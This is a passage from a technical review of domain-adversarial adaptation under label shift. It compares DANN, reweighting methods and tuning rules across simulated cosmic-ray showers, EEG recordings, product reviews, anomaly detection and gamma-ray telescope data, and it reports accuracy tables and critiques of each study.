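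An earlier paper, *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019), also trained new domain classifiers on already trained features. Their accuracy fell from 99.0% before adversarial training to 78.2% after it, which the paper presents as confirmation that the training worked. *A Multimodal Domain-Adversarial Network for Fragmentation Background Suppression in AMS Heavy Nuclei* (2026) uses gradient reversal to make a classifier trained on simulated particles reliable on real ones. Kharuk's result suggests that such studies need a newly trained classifier to check whether the features really match.

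The 94% accuracy also limits what the proofs establish about trained networks. A domain classifier with a 6% error rate shows that the source and target features are at least 1 − 2 × 0.06 = 0.88 apart in total variation distance. The bound for approximate alignment subtracts this distance from the gap in class proportions, so it guarantees a nonzero error only if the gap exceeds 0.88. For the energies, the gap is 0.114, so the bound is negative.

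Kharuk measured this only where the spectra matched, so the distance between features in the failed runs is unknown. The harm in those runs does not require perfect alignment, however, because training pushes the encoder towards alignment and can bias the estimates long before it gets there. The proofs, which assume perfect alignment, therefore correctly predict the direction of the bias but not its size.

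### Reweighting the simulated showers

Kharuk's correction, adaptive domain adaptation (ADA), extends IWDAN's class weights from classification to energy estimation. After each epoch, it sorts the estimated energies into ten equal bins. The new weight of a simulated shower in the domain loss is the share of real showers in its bin divided by the share of simulated ones. If a bin holds 30% of the real showers and 10% of the simulated ones, the new weight is 3. The next epoch uses a weighted average of the new and old weights, so if the old weight was 1, the result is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6.

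These weights use predicted shares on both sides and don't correct for misclassification, as IWDAN does with its confusion matrix. They are therefore wrong whenever the network mispredicts real energies, which is the problem adaptation is supposed to fix.

Kharuk compared ADA with DANN at three rates of weakening while varying the guessed spectrum.

| Guessed spectrum | DANN | ADA |
|---|---|---|
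| Correct | 0.008 to 0.030 | about 0.05 |
| Average energy too high by 0.3 | 0.09 to 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.09 |

ADA does better than plain DANN when the guess is poor, but worse when the guess is close to the truth, because its weights fluctuate and add noise to the domain loss. ADA's error also depends on the direction of the physics mismatch. If the network overestimates real energies, ADA gives more weight to high-energy simulated showers, which reinforces the overestimate.

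With all three differences at once, ADA could do worse than no adaptation. When real signals weakened more slowly than simulated ones, the unadapted network had an error of 0.07, while ADA's reached about 0.12 with the worst guess of the spectrum. Kharuk's remedy is to use the estimated spectrum as the new guess and retrain. In one such case, a few rounds cut the error from 0.113 to 0.045. When the first estimate was already good, repeating the process raised the error slightly, from 0.055 to 0.062.

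### Whether to adapt, and how strongly

Because adaptation does harm when only the spectrum differs, Kharuk proposes a test to run beforehand, using an autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct only simulated showers. If it reconstructs real showers as well as simulated ones, the two probably look alike at any given energy, and Kharuk advises against adapting. The ratio of the real to the simulated reconstruction error was 1.0 when only the spectrum differed and about 20 when the pulse shape or the rate of weakening differed.

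The test needs simulated examples across the whole range of energies, because an autoencoder may reconstruct a rare kind of shower badly even when the physics is right. When the ratio is high, which is when DANN is most dangerous, the test gives no information about the spectrum. It also cannot detect a change in what the same input means. In the invented X-ray example, every hospital has only two kinds of film, so an autoencoder trained at the source would reconstruct the films of all four targets. Following the test would then mean not adapting, even where a new scanner had changed the meaning of a shadow.

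If the test favours adaptation, λ still needs a value. The range that worked was 0.005 to 0.05 for the pulse shape, 0.04 to 0.09 for the rate of weakening and 0.005 to 0.02 for both together, so a value that suits one problem can fail on another. Kharuk chooses λ without target labels in two steps:

1. Train several networks from different random starting weights at each λ. Discard a setting if more than 30% of its networks have a source error above three times that of the unadapted network.
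2. Measure how much the estimated target spectra differ between the networks at each remaining setting. This spread is near zero for a very small λ, rises as adaptation begins, falls again and finally grows as training becomes unstable. Choose the λ at the low point after the first peak.

On the one problem where Kharuk compared four possible signals, ranking the settings by spread gave the same order as ranking them by true error. The accuracy of a newly fitted domain classifier had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the true ranking. The stability of a single network's predictions under small input changes ranked the settings backwards, since a network can keep making the same wrong prediction when its input changes slightly.

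In every case Kharuk studied, the rule found a setting with an error within 25% of the best available. That setting can still be poor, because DANN sometimes fails at every λ, as it did with the wrong physics and the wrong spectrum.

### Brain recordings from children and mice

People and animals differ in how often they perform each behaviour, so class proportions vary naturally between individuals. Li, Murias and colleagues (2019), in *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, treat each individual as a domain. Their method, DATS, finds the mixture of classes whose average source features best match the average target features. It uses that mixture to weight the source examples in DANN's domain loss, and gives more influence to source domains that resemble the target.

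They first tested it on four digit datasets, giving each its own random class proportions. Each dataset served once as the target, with the other three as sources. The "reweighting only" column uses the estimator of Lipton and colleagues without alignment.

| Target | Source-only | ADDA | DANN | Reweighting only | DATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 84.8% | 94.8% | 81.5% | 97.3% |
| MNIST-M | 57.3% | 54.4% | 56.6% | 42.0% | 68.2% |
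| USPS | 89.0% | 79.5% | 89.5% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| SVHN | 41.5% | 30.8% | 45.0% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Brain recordings, 22 children | 62.1% | – | 63.8% | 53.6% | 67.2% |
| Brain recordings, 29 mice | 74.5% | – | 75.1% | Did not converge | 77.2% |

In a study with differing class proportions, ADDA scored 3 to 11 points below the source-only model on all four digit targets, while DANN scored close to it or above it. Few studies test ADDA under these conditions, and the result fits the prediction that ADDA is especially vulnerable to them. But the study has no control with equal proportions, so part of ADDA's lower performance may come from having three different sources.

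For the children, who were receiving treatment for autism, the task was to tell whether a scalp EEG recording was made before treatment, six months after it or twelve months after it. The share of recordings from each stage differed from child to child. For the mice, the task was to tell from brain electrode recordings whether the animal was in its home cage, in an open field or hanging by its tail. The mouse data were balanced, so Li and colleagues altered the proportions slightly to imitate freely chosen behaviour.

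DANN gained 1.7 points over the source-only model on the children and 0.6 on the mice, so neither dataset shows negative transfer. DATS gained another 3.4 points on the children and 2.1 on the mice. Some of that extra gain may come from DATS favouring similar individuals, which DANN does not do. The paper does not report how much the results vary between runs, and with 22 children a gain of a point or two could be due to chance.

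Reweighting without alignment lost 8.5 points on the children's data. Brain activity differs from child to child, which breaks the estimator's label shift assumption. Real behavioural data combine these individual differences with differing class proportions, so neither plain alignment nor plain reweighting suits them well.

### Product reviews

Peng and Zhang (2020), in *Weighed Domain-Invariant Representation Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Analysis*, used the Amazon reviews but made the target classes unequal. The source had 1,000 reviews per class, while 75% of the target reviews had up to three stars and 25% had four or five. The ceiling on target accuracy is 75%, as in the cats and dogs example.

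They also built a three-class version with target proportions of 17%, 50% and 33%, where the ceiling is 83%. The table gives averages over twelve transfers between books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. The weighted version of DANN learns the class weights together with the encoder, starting from the source-only model's predictions, and then uses those weights to adjust the final predictions.

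| Task | Ceiling | Source-only | DANN | Weighted DANN | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 75% | 82.7% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Three classes | 83% | 59.5% | 59.9% | 60.8% | 60.7% |

With two classes, DANN was worse than the source-only model on all twelve transfers, by 0.9 to 5.6 points. With three classes, the two were about equal on average. As with the digits, alignment hurt where the source-only model was already above the ceiling. DANN's 79.4% was also above the ceiling, so alignment was again incomplete.

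In a further test, Peng and Zhang used source and target data from the same kind of product, with only the class proportions differing (50/50 and 75/25). They aligned the features with CMD, which matches their averages and higher moments without a domain classifier. Accuracy generally fell as they increased the strength of alignment from zero. Moment matching therefore has the same problem as adversarial alignment when class proportions differ.

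Even with the true weights, DANN was only 1.4 points above the source-only model. This version of DANN also adjusts its final predictions to the target proportions, which Peng and Zhang did not do for the source-only model. The adjustment may account for most of the gain, as on the online comments in RLSbench.

The reviews are real, but Peng and Zhang created the imbalance by choosing which ones to include, as in the altered image benchmarks.

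### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detectors usually learn only from normal examples. *Anomaly Detection with Domain Adaptation* (Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve, 2020) trains one on many normal source images and a few normal target images, 50 for digits and 10 for the object photographs of Office-Home. An adversarially trained encoder extracts features common to both domains, and a standard detector called an isolation forest flags images whose features are unusual. Each digit or object in turn served as the normal class. From MNIST to USPS, the average AUC was about 91%. An isolation forest trained on the 50 target digits alone reached 86%, and adding the MNIST digits without adaptation lowered this to 55%, which is negative transfer in the strict sense.

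The adapted detector improved for about five epochs of training and then slowly got worse. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the Jensen-Shannon lower bound, arguing that the source and target define "normal" differently. The evidence does not support this. The bound depends on the share of anomalies in each domain, not on how an anomaly is defined, and the experiment neither varied nor measured that share. Even if 10% of the source and 20% of the target were normal, the bound would only imply a joint error of at least 0.7%. AUC also does not depend on the share of anomalies. Overfitting to the few target images, or a poor match between features, could produce the same curve.

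### From simulated detectors to real ones

Kharuk's experiment establishes a mechanism under conditions that real detectors do not meet. All nine stations record every shower, the mismatches follow simple formulas, and the experiment uses only one small network. The results also depend on the optimiser, since switching from stochastic gradient descent with momentum to the more common Adam made the target error about three times as large. The sizes of the errors, the useful range of λ and the 25% margin are therefore unlikely to carry over unchanged.

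Label shift does occur in real data. In *Isotropic diffuse gamma-ray flux limits from Carpet-3 experiment data using neural networks*, Dzhappuev, Dzaparova and colleagues (2026) searched for gamma rays among 161,076 showers that the Carpet-3 array in the Caucasus recorded between 2022 and 2026. Their simulation contained far more high-energy showers than nature does, so the domain classifier could easily recognise simulated showers by their energy. They therefore gave it simulated protons whose shower sizes matched the real data. They left out simulated gamma rays because almost all real showers come from protons and other nuclei, and including gamma rays would have pushed the network to classify real showers as gamma rays.

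Adaptation reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's outputs for real showers and simulated protons by a factor of about 15. The network was trained to bring these outputs closer, so the reduction cannot confirm that the classifications are right, and real showers have no labels to check against. Aligning the real data with protons alone could also hide some of the signal, because it pushes the features of any gamma rays in the data towards those of protons. Dzhappuev and colleagues found more gamma-ray candidates than expected at energies below 1 PeV, but they attribute no physical meaning to the excess because the simulation may be inaccurate there.

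A series of studies on LST-1, a gamma-ray telescope on La Palma, compares the same method on simulated and real data. In *Deep unsupervised domain adaptation applied to the Cherenkov Telescope Array Large-Sized Telescope*, Dell'aiera, Jacquemont and colleagues (2023) added noise to simulated images to imitate a brighter night sky. DANN and two other methods recovered much of the lost performance. The source and target had the same class balance in that test, and the researchers warned that this would not be true of real data.

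Dellaiera, Plard and colleagues (2024) then applied DANN to real observations of the Crab Nebula, along with a version that, like the Carpet-3 analysis, compares real data only with simulated protons. Both recovered part of the loss, mostly under moonlight. Adjusting the brightness of the night sky in the simulation worked better, and after that adjustment, adaptation brought no further gain and made the results more variable. In *Deep Learning for Cherenkov Astronomy* (2026), Grolleron, Plard and colleagues still considered matching the simulation to the data the best option. When they did this and measured arrival times relative to the brightest pixels, their network was up to three times as sensitive as the standard analysis at low energies.
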